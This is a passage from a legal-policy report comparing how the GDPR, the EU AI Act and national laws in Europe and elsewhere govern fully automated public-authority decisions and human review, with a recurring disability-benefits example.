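The exceptions for contracts and consent are of little use to most public authorities. A benefits agency doesn't make a contract with claimants. Consent must be freely given, which is unlikely under recital 43 where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is asking. A claimant who needs the money to pay her rent can hardly refuse the agency's terms. The contract exception is more useful to some public bodies, such as a city-owned housing company that signs leases with tenants.

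The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by a law that lays down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example, which shows that the drafters had governments in mind.

The safeguards in Article 22 depend on the legal ground for the automated decision. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not mention decisions authorised by law. Read literally, it guarantees human intervention to someone whose online loan application a bank refuses, but not to someone whose benefit the state refuses. A government could then argue that other measures, such as regular audits of the software and an appeal to a court, are suitable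 safeguards.

Recital 71 covers the gap by listing human intervention among the safeguards that should apply "in any case". A recital alone cannot impose this on governments, but in *SCHUFA* the Court used it to interpret the legal-authorisation exception. The Court stated that the measures in an authorising law must include at least a right to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. This statement was again part of the reasoning, in a case about a private company, but it makes it risky for a government to authorise automated decisions by law without providing for human review.

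The Court added that an authorising law must comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its general principles and its rules on when processing personal data is lawful. The German court doubted that Germany's provision on credit scores did so, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to decide.

Disability claims face a further condition because they involve health data, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Article 22(4) forbids automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law provides for the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. That law must also be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. An ordinary power to process medical files for social security would not be enough. A state therefore needs a stronger legal basis to automate disability benefits than to automate parking permits.

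Article 23 also allows governments to restrict the right in Article 22, even though Article 22 is supposed to bind them. They must do so by law, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives, which include taxation and social security. It must also respect the essence of fundamental rights, and a court can strike it down.

### How far this keeps officials in charge

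A law that lets a benefits agency's software refuse claims could well satisfy Article 22 if it identifies the benefits concerned, requires the agency to test the software for errors, lets anyone who is refused ask an official to reconsider, and meets the conditions for health data. The agency could then lawfully send the disability claimant a refusal that nobody had read.

The GDPR requires a human to make the decision only where no law authorises automation. Where a law does, a human must review the decision only if the person affected asks, so it is misleading to say that the GDPR keeps humans in charge of the state. An agency that refuses 100,000 claims and receives 5,000 requests for review needs officials for only those 5,000 cases, and it could automate every favourable decision as well. The GDPR would therefore do little to stop a country from automating its claims and gaining a cost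 advantage over one that has officials decide every claim.

The need for legal authorisation places some limits on agencies. They can't just buy the software and switch it on, and ministers have to defend the plan openly, at least if it goes through parliament. Under recital 41, however, a legal basis under the GDPR doesn't have to be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, though it must be clear, precise and foreseeable. In some countries a government decree might be enough.

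The argument from democratic control is the hardest to reconcile with this design, because by the time an official reviews one refusal, the software has already applied the policy in every other case.

### Police and border authorities

Authorities that prevent, investigate or prosecute crime follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions authorised by a law with appropriate safeguards, so consent or a contract is not enough. The safeguards must include "at least the right to obtain human intervention".

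| Ground for automating the decision | Use to a public authority | Human intervention in the binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (GDPR) | Small, since few authorities contract with the people they decide about | Guaranteed |
| Explicit consent (GDPR) | Small, since people can rarely refuse an authority freely | Guaranteed |
| Authorisation by law (GDPR) | The main route | Only "suitable measures", which the Court reads as including human intervention |
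| Authorisation by law (Law Enforcement Directive) | The only route | Guaranteed |

The Directive is thus more explicit than the GDPR about the exception that governments use. It is narrower in another respect, because it would not usually cover a purely favourable decision, which has no adverse legal effect. As a directive, it also depends on national laws to put it into practice. The human intervention it guarantees may still come after the decision.

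The EU's 2016 directive on airline passenger records sets a stricter rule. Police units may automatically compare passenger data with databases and risk criteria, but a person must individually review every match before the unit passes it on for action. Authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects a passenger based only on the automated processing. Member states therefore accepted a human check on every match, whether or not the passenger asks for one. The software discards the passengers who don't match, which leaves a manageable number of cases for people to review. A welfare agency that sent only its likely refusals to officials would follow the same pattern.

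### The right to an explanation

Human review is of limited use to someone who does not know what went wrong. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their data and, if an organisation makes solely automated decisions about them, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not adequately explained the assessment, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. In the dispute that followed, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

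The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data to reach its result. The firm could not simply give her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For the disability claimant, the agency could explain that the software rejected her claim because she entered 1,000 metres as her walking distance, and that it would have accepted any distance below 200 metres. She would then see that the form had recorded only her good days.

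A firm cannot automatically refuse a request for an explanation by citing trade secrets. If it claims that the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access when business secrets were at stake. This helps people challenge governments that buy software and then cite the supplier's confidentiality to avoid explaining a decision.

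However, the case concerned a private firm, and the right it interpreted is certain to apply only to automated decisions covered by Article 22. If an official really decides the claim with the software's help, the claimant may have to rely on her country's ordinary duty to give reasons. Adding an official can therefore reduce what the agency must explain about the software. *SCHUFA* limits this effect, because the software's score may still count as a decision if the official draws strongly on it.

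### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package's AI part became law in the summer of 2026, but the GDPR part is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. The three grounds, including authorisation by law, would have stayed. The change would have made Article 22 clearer, because nobody could have read it as merely a right to object. But the grounds would no longer have been exceptions to a right, and courts usually interpret such exceptions narrowly. According to a June 2026 note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the Commission said it did not intend to weaken existing protections.

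The Commission's other proposed change concerned contracts. Under the present rule, a company may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make the decision instead. Removing this obstacle would have made a considerable difference to an online lender but almost none to a benefits agency, which could already automate decisions under a law authorising it. For public authorities, the dispute has mostly been about the principle that Article 22 expresses.

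The data-protection authorities responded with a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, opposed the change to Article 22, which it called one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. By March, the Council had produced a compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, and EDRi welcomed it in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

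In *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), European tech associations argued for simplification in general, saying that clear, consistent and risk-based rules would let companies spend less time on compliance and more on building products, without lowering privacy protection. This is a reasonable argument for settling what "necessary" means for contracts, but a weaker one for public authorities, whose automation depends on what national lawmakers authorise.

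In April, at the request of several governments, the Council's Cypriot Presidency returned to Article 22 and proposed wording for it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators, states that this wording "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and keeps the provision as a right. According to the note, the Presidency also took further account of the data-protection authorities' opinion when it prepared the text as a whole.

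But the Presidency kept the Commission's point about contracts. Recital 38 in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the revised text of 21 May, again begins from the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, then explains that an organisation may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. Critics who wanted a bolder reform disliked this kind of compromise. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for trimming the law itself while adding to the recitals, leaving more to regulators' interpretation.

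A less prominent change, to the rules on access requests, may matter more to people who deal with public authorities. The May text would let an organisation charge for or refuse a request if it can show that the person had an abusive intention, such as deliberately burdening public authorities. Since the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* depends on access requests, an agency might use this change against a welfare-rights group that helped hundreds of claimants ask how the agency's software worked. The agency would have to prove the intention, and under the text repeated requests are not automatically excessive. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's final position still includes a test of abusive intention.

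The Council adopted that position, its mandate for negotiations with Parliament, on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers personal data, research, AI and access requests but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the May wording survived. We cannot safely assume that it did, because the Council revised other provisions over the same months. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the Council kept a clause on the use of personal data for AI in the February text, reduced it to a recital in May and restored it to the main text in September, after Ireland had taken over the Presidency.

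Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October. Its civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft report in June, and MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) found that it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier draft. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays the privacy group noyb's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have tried to keep the law as it is. Talks with the Council can begin only once Parliament has agreed on its mandate. Until the two adopt a new text, authorities have to follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

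## How far have national laws allowed fully automated decisions?

EU governments can authorise automated decisions by law, and they have used this freedom very differently. Sweden used one sentence of law to allow automated decisions throughout its administration, while Finland wrote a chapter of conditions. France prohibits full automation of any decision that uses health data. Outside the EU, Britain has dropped most of Article 22 of the GDPR, Brazil no longer guarantees review by a person, and Canada requires an official only where the stakes are high.

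### Germany

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue decisions without any official's involvement. The text, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, requires that a separate legal provision permit this, so each field needs its own. The decision must also involve neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has such a margin when it applies a vague standard and the courts check its judgement only in part, as when examiners mark a state exam. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting-fee notices automatically, with the same exclusion of discretion and margin of assessment. Households pay this fee at a flat rate, so most notices require little judgement.

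Tax offices and social-security agencies have more freedom to automate. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that their codes allow full automation wherever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and that the authorities choose whether to automate. Most German states have copied section 35a for their own authorities, but much of the government's high-volume casework is in taxes and benefits, where the looser rules apply. The woman with the fluctuating illness would come under the social-security rule.

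The ban on automating discretionary decisions also protects people less than it seems to, because a question of fact can be very hard to answer without being a matter of discretion in law. How far a claimant can walk is one such question. German law deals with this problem separately by requiring an authority that automates to take account of relevant facts the person reports, even if the automatic procedure would have missed them. In tax law, a taxpayer who writes an explanation in a designated field of the return gives the office a reason to pass the case to an official. A similar field would let the claimant describe her bad days before the software could refuse her claim. This is probably a cheap way to provide prior human decisions, because most people have nothing unusual to explain.

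Section 35a creates no right to human review. Someone who receives an automated decision has to use the ordinary objection procedure, where one exists, or go to court. The decision may also be harder to challenge because, as Ludwigs and Velling describe, German law already made exceptions to the duties to hear people and give reasons when authorities used automatic equipment.

### Sweden and Finland

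Section 28 of Sweden's 2017 Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. The section does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate law in each field. An authority must still have a legal basis for its actions and be objective, impartial and proportionate, according to the Act's text in Svensk författningssamling (2017), the official statute series. An authority whose software refused people because its form could not record a fluctuating illness might breach those duties, but someone would have to challenge the refusal.

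The Act gives people no specific right to human intervention after an automated refusal. They can appeal, as they could against an official's decision, and the agency must correct some decisions that are plainly wrong. Without a right to human intervention, section 28 is a doubtful basis for automation under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice stated in *SCHUFA* that an authorising law must provide at least for such intervention. Sectoral laws may provide that right in some fields.

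Swedish municipalities could not legally automate decisions until the law changed in 2022. Sundsvalls kommun announced in *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) that it would automate decisions on school transport only in cases governed by clear rules. Section 28 does not impose this limit on state agencies.

Finland put a similar limit into its statute. Parliament approved the rules in February 2023 and they took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for existing systems to adapt, according to *Automated decision-making*, a notice from Varma, a pension insurer to which the rules apply. Under section 53e, as set out in the Finnish Parliament's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, an authority may close a case without a person reviewing and approving the decision if the software follows rules fixed in advance and nothing in the case calls for individual consideration. The authority decides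 beforehand which circumstances call for such consideration. An agency that had never thought about fluctuating illnesses could therefore, in good faith, let software decide cases involving them.

The law requires preset rules, which excludes systems that learn their own. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, described the law as limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions, and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, states that it does not use learning AI for such decisions. PRH, the patent and registration office, explains that when its system only drafts a decision for an officer, this does not count as automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the officer signs every draft, the person affected may have fewer safeguards than under full automation.

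Where the rules do apply, people learn that software decided their case and can seek administrative review of a negative decision, according to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*. The agency must also issue a decision explaining why each automated procedure is lawful. Finnish law also allows some reviews to be automated. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has been able to grant review requests automatically, even those with new evidence, but an official always issues an adverse decision. A person who is refused twice therefore gets at least one human decision, and the agency saves its officials' time on requests it would grant anyway.

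### France and software that changes its own rules

In 2018, the French parliament amended the 1978 data-protection law to let agencies take individual decisions by algorithm alone. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm decided, and the algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records. The person must be able to lodge an administrative appeal, which software alone may not decide. A French agency could not send the disability claimant an automated refusal, because her claim depends on her health.

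A group of senators challenged the amendment before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect. They objected especially to algorithms that learn, arguing that an agency using one would be applying rules that nobody had set or knew in advance. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. The agency must understand and control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't explain without revealing a legally protected secret.

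This is narrower than a ban on self-learning algorithms, though it is often called one. An agency could train a model on past cases, stop the training, test the result and approve it for use, because the model would no longer be revising its own rules. The agency would still have to explain individual results, which might be the harder condition to meet for a large neural network.

### Britain after Article 22

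Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A council that wants software to decide on parking permits no longer needs a law that specifically authorises automation, but it still needs the legal power to issue permits and a lawful ground for using people's data.

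The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive data, including health data. Software may take a significant decision using such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and either a contract makes it necessary or the law requires or authorises it. The government could argue that the law authorises the disability claimant's automated refusal, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to take benefit decisions on the minister's behalf. It would still have to show that the refusal serves a substantial public interest.

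Public bodies that automate significant decisions must tell people about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that these safeguards were in some ways vaguer than those in the previous law, which set out explicitly when an authority had to notify people of an automated decision. The charity feared that an authority might now just put general information in an online privacy notice, which would help few of the people who needed to know that their refusal was automated.

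It also disputed the government's claim that limiting the ban to sensitive data would reduce discrimination. In 2020, an algorithm lowered the exam grades of disadvantaged pupils in England without using sensitive data. Another concern was ministers' power to define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, but the Act sets no minimum standard, such as requiring that the reviewer have authority to change the decision, so ministers could in principle decide that a brief check is enough.

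The police follow separate rules, which the Act also loosened. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, for example, the police can withhold the usual safeguards, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, whether or not the suspect asks or knows about it. For the intelligence services, a process counts as entirely automated only if it gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

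Official guidance may add more. The data-protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and *Crime and Policing Bill*, a minister's letter (Katz, 2026), confirmed plans for a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The letter also cites a covenant, signed by all chief constables, that bars officers from accepting AI outputs uncritically. Neither the guidance nor the covenant restores the general ban.

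### Four countries outside Europe

Canada requires more human involvement in decisions that could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds most federal departments but not the provinces. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible, software may decide alone. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department must also explain the decision to the person affected and tell them about any way to challenge it.

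Denying someone a disability pension could affect them for years, which suggests at least level III. But the department scores itself, and if it wants to decide without officials, it has a reason to describe the effects as moderate. The questionnaire also lowers a department's score if it has taken enough measures to reduce risk. This encourages precautions, but it means that documenting them well can move a system from a level that requires an official to one that does not. However, the Directive covers systems that merely support a decision, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign off on the system's output.

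Brazil's data-protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have a natural person review a decision made solely by automated means. A presidential decree removed the words "by a natural person" before the law took effect. In 2019, Congress tried to restore human review for some organisations, leaving the details to the regulator, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause and Congress did not override the veto. People can still ask public authorities and companies for a review, but software may carry it out, and software that applies the same rules to the same data will presumably give the same answer. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would bring back human review for high-risk systems.

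Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. When such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law applies to state bodies as well as companies. On paper, this right to refuse goes further than Brazil's right to a review. But Article 24 does not state who must decide after a refusal, or how soon, and an applicant who refuses an automated denial of benefits may still not receive them.

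The United States has no general federal ban on automated decisions. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Like the Canadian directive, it can apply even when a person formally decides. Agencies must test such systems, ensure suitable human oversight and give people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Their chief AI officers can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum replaced Biden administration guidance that had also directed agencies to let people opt for a human instead where practicable. Constitutional rights to a fair hearing apply regardless of the guidance.

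| Country | What software may decide alone | What the person can ask for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Decisions without discretion or a margin of assessment, if another provision permits it; looser rules for tax and social security | Ordinary objection, where available, or a court case |
| Sweden | Any administrative decision, unless another law prevents it | Ordinary appeal |
| Finland | Decisions under preset rules that need no individual consideration | Administrative review of a negative decision |
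| France | Decisions without sensitive data, if the agency controls and can explain the software | An explanation, and an appeal that software alone may not decide |
| United Kingdom | Most decisions; stricter conditions for sensitive data | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Canada (federal) | Decisions at the two lower impact levels | An explanation and any existing means of challenge |
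| Brazil | No general requirement of a human | A review, which software may carry out |
| China | No general requirement of a human, but decisions must be transparent and fair | An explanation, and a right to refuse if the effect is major |
| United States (federal) | No general ban; human oversight of high-impact AI | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |

### The reasons legislators gave

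Domestic problems explain most of the changes in Europe. Germany introduced section 35a through a law modernising tax procedure, which also lets software select the tax returns that officials examine. Under the law, tax offices should consider the economy of administration when they use the software, and must pick some returns at random for a full human check. The law was evidently meant to save officials' time for cases that needed it. The Swedish Government's *En modern och rättssäker förvaltning* (2017), the bill behind the act, opens with the importance of public confidence that authorities work responsibly and correctly. The government added automated decisions to section 28 of the act mainly to make clear that agencies did not need a special law for each use.

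In Finland, the main pressure for legislation was legal. Kommunförbundet's *Automatiskt beslutsfattande* (2021), a presentation from the association of municipalities, lists objections by parliament's constitutional committee in 2017 and 2019 and the parliamentary ombudsman's 2019 objections concerning the tax authority. It also notes that government already used automation. A justice ministry memorandum by Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen (2020), *Bedömningspromemoria om behovet av att reglera den allmänna lagstiftningen i anslutning till*, then examined the need for general legislation. The 2023 law gave existing practice a legal basis but also attached conditions to it, so it did not simply loosen the rules. Staffing and cost were secondary pressures. The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* reports that Finland's AI strategy called for a more modern public sector to cope with an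 ageing population, and that supporters of automation expected considerable savings.

The British government gave economic growth and better digital public services as reasons for its data bill as a whole. A minister, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, told peers that the bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. That figure covers measures ranging from digital identity checks to a map of underground pipes, so it does not show what automated decisions would contribute. The official impact assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), justified the change to Article 22 on the ground that unclear wording meant organisations rarely applied it as intended. The assessment mentions international competitiveness, but in connection with a scheme that helps customers share their data with other firms.

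Unclear wording would be a reason to clarify the rule, as the Act did by defining a solely automated decision, but it is a weaker reason to remove the ban from most decisions. The Public Law Project pointed out that the minister, Baroness Jones, had defended the clause as a way to ensure that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine", although the clause allowed more such decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records that a peer asked in committee whether the government would at least consider exceptions to protect children. People discussed cost more openly outside parliament. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025), an opinion piece, observed that public authorities hoped for a "massive reduction" in the cost of running public services.

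When Bolsonaro vetoed compulsory human review in Brazil, he argued that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. He also mentioned inflation in his veto message, but did not argue that government offices needed relief from the requirement.

The United States comes closest to citing rivalry between countries as a reason. The April 2025 memorandum implemented an executive order that aimed to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, partly for economic competitiveness and national security. But the order was mainly about leadership in the technology, and the United States was not trying to match an advantage gained by any foreign benefits office.

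### A race, or separate choices?

These laws don't fit the pattern of a race to automate well. In a race, states would loosen their laws in response to one another, above all for decisions that affect where firms and skilled people go. Sweden and France acted around the time the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the GDPR gave them a reason to legislate without any pressure from a rival. Finland added conditions to automation it already had. Canada extended its directive in 2023 to cover more systems. The German and Nordic rules apply to all kinds of routine decisions, including taxes and fees that residents can't avoid by choosing another country's office. Governments do study each other's rules, and a report on digital administrative law from the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) considers harmonisation, but a government can copy a neighbour's idea without fearing that the neighbour will gain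 an advantage.

Governments' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives, because a government worried about falling behind other countries might prefer to talk about better services. Still, German, Finnish and British officials had ample reason to automate even if no other country did, because most of the costs they hoped to save were domestic.

Competition could weaken human-decision requirements indirectly in Brazil and Britain, where a single data-protection law covers both companies and public authorities. A government that relaxes the rule to help lenders or start-ups also relaxes it for benefits agencies, even if nobody argued that they needed it. Canada avoids this with a directive that applies only to government. An international commitment limited to public authorities would likewise let states relax the rules for business while keeping human decisions in their own offices.

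Foreign influence on the British law seems to have worked mainly in the opposite direction. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate. According to Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live*, the new rules on automated decisions drew the Commission's scrutiny, and fear of losing adequacy status stopped the government from pursuing a much broader overhaul. As the impact assessment correctly says, an adequate country need not have the same rules as the EU, so Britain could drop the general ban and keep its data flows. The risk of losing adequacy status did not preserve the requirement that a law authorise the automation.

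## Does the EU AI Act require a human to decide?

When a public authority uses AI for sensitive decisions, the EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they decide each case. It applies alongside Article 22 of the GDPR, so an agency whose AI refuses claims by itself still needs a law that authorises this. The Act contains the most detailed AI rules that European governments share, and the EU intends to implement the Framework Convention through it.

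### Which government systems are high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These systems are lawful, but the Act imposes duties on the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and on the *deployer*, here the authority that uses it. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, and within each area only the uses it specifies count as high-risk. The table covers the four areas most relevant to public authorities. It draws on the Act's recitals and on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding.

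| Area | High-risk uses | Examples outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and public services | Judging eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits; flagging claims for fraud checks | Tax remission; companies' claims for costs; sending a file to the right office |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detectors; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine visa, asylum and residence applications; identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
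| Policing | Lie detectors; judging the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; profiling during investigations | Administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities |
| Justice | Helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | Anonymising judgments and similar support tasks |

Invalidity benefits are on the Commission's list, so an AI system that scored the disability claimant or recommended a refusal would be high-risk. Having an official approve the result would not change this, because under the draft guidelines a provider cannot take a system out of the category simply by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when a human really makes the decision. A tool like Nevada's, which drafts rulings on unemployment claims, would be high-risk in the EU even if the referee spent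 a whole day on each one.

A provider can exempt a listed system that does not materially influence the decision, such as one that only does preparatory work. The provider makes this assessment itself but can never exempt a system that profiles people. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats software that summarises medical reports as exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition matters because, if the official relied on a summary that left out the claimant's bad days, the software would have shaped a refusal without any of the high-risk duties applying.

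The Act does not cover every automated decision-making system, as the European Commission points out, because an AI system has to *infer* from its input how to produce its output. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that rejects the claim of anyone who enters a walking distance above 200 metres is therefore not an AI system under the Act, even if no official ever sees the claim. Finland allows full automation only under preset rules, so many of its automated decisions probably fall outside the Act. The boundary is blurred, however, because a list of AI technologies that the EU added to the Act in 2026 includes expert and knowledge-based systems, which also rely on knowledge that people have encoded.

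Annex III also omits most permits and licences, apart from those in migration, although a recital in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) warns that biased tools for scoring permit and licence applications can restrict people's rights. Systems that assess only companies are not high-risk under the benefits heading, and the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore leaves states mostly free to automate factory permits and military administration, as Article 22 does.

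### What providers and authorities must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

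Article 26 requires the authority to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the authority must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. But the article leaves the authority free to organise its own staff, and sets no minimum number of overseers for a given number of cases.

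Together, these two articles could indirectly create a human-decision requirement. If the instructions require an official to approve every refusal, the authority has to comply. But an authority could avoid this expense by choosing a system with less demanding instructions, or by building one and writing the instructions itself. If it built its own system, it would also have to meet the provider's duties, as it would if it used a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims.

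*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council of June 13 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that Article 27 requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The authority must describe who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then report the results to the regulator. An agency could write that two supervisors will check a sample of refusals every Friday. Article 27 requires the agency to disclose that arrangement, but not to have an official read each claim.

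Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the authority to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, this right clearly covers decisions that officials make with a system's help. The disability claimant could therefore learn that software had recommended refusing her claim, even though an official signed the decision. Article 86 would not entitle her to have another official reconsider the claim.

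### Intervening and deciding

None of Articles 14, 26, 27 and 86 requires an official to decide, or even read, each benefit claim. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but no provision specifies how often they must look for situations that call for it. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that takes an application, checks it against other databases and generates the decision on eligibility. The Commission does not suggest that an official must then approve the result.

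The drafters wrote stricter rules where they wanted them. A recital on the courts states that the final decision must remain a human activity, and the Act contains no similar statement about benefits offices. Article 14 itself requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them. That rule would hardly be needed if ordinary oversight already required a person to approve every result.

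Article 14 arguably requires more, because oversight must be *effective* and in proportion to the risk. If software refused 100,000 disability claims and nobody read any of them, a court might find the oversight ineffective. Checking a sample might not be enough either if the mistakes were rare, serious and hard to spot from the logs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. A strict court could therefore require more frequent checks, perhaps of every refusal in a sensitive programme. But it would have to derive that duty from the word "effectively", and an agency planning its staffing today could reasonably assume that no such duty exists.

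The Act raises the cost of using AI in all 27 member states, which should reduce what any of them gains by automating before the others. The reduction is probably small, because the cost of oversight need not rise in proportion to the caseload. A team of five supervisors might oversee a system that decides 1,000 claims a month or one that decides 50,000. The agency would still save the salaries of most of the officials who used to decide those claims.

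### The two-person rule

The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule applies to every match, whether or not the person concerned objects.

Even here, the two people only confirm someone's identity. They don't have to decide whether to arrest or question that person. The rule's recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, accordingly describes it as an "enhanced human oversight requirement". One of the two may be the person operating the system, and recording their separate checks in the system's log can be enough.

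The exception covers the authorities most likely to use this technology. The requirement for two people does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government that thought the second check was slowing border crossings could therefore remove it through national law, without other member states' agreement. This makes the rule poorly suited to stopping states from undercutting each other, though the EU may never have intended it for that purpose.

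When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 also prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the identification system's output. Unlike the Law Enforcement Directive, it makes no exception for decisions authorised by another law. However, a single officer can satisfy this requirement by considering the match together with other evidence.

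### The delay until December 2027

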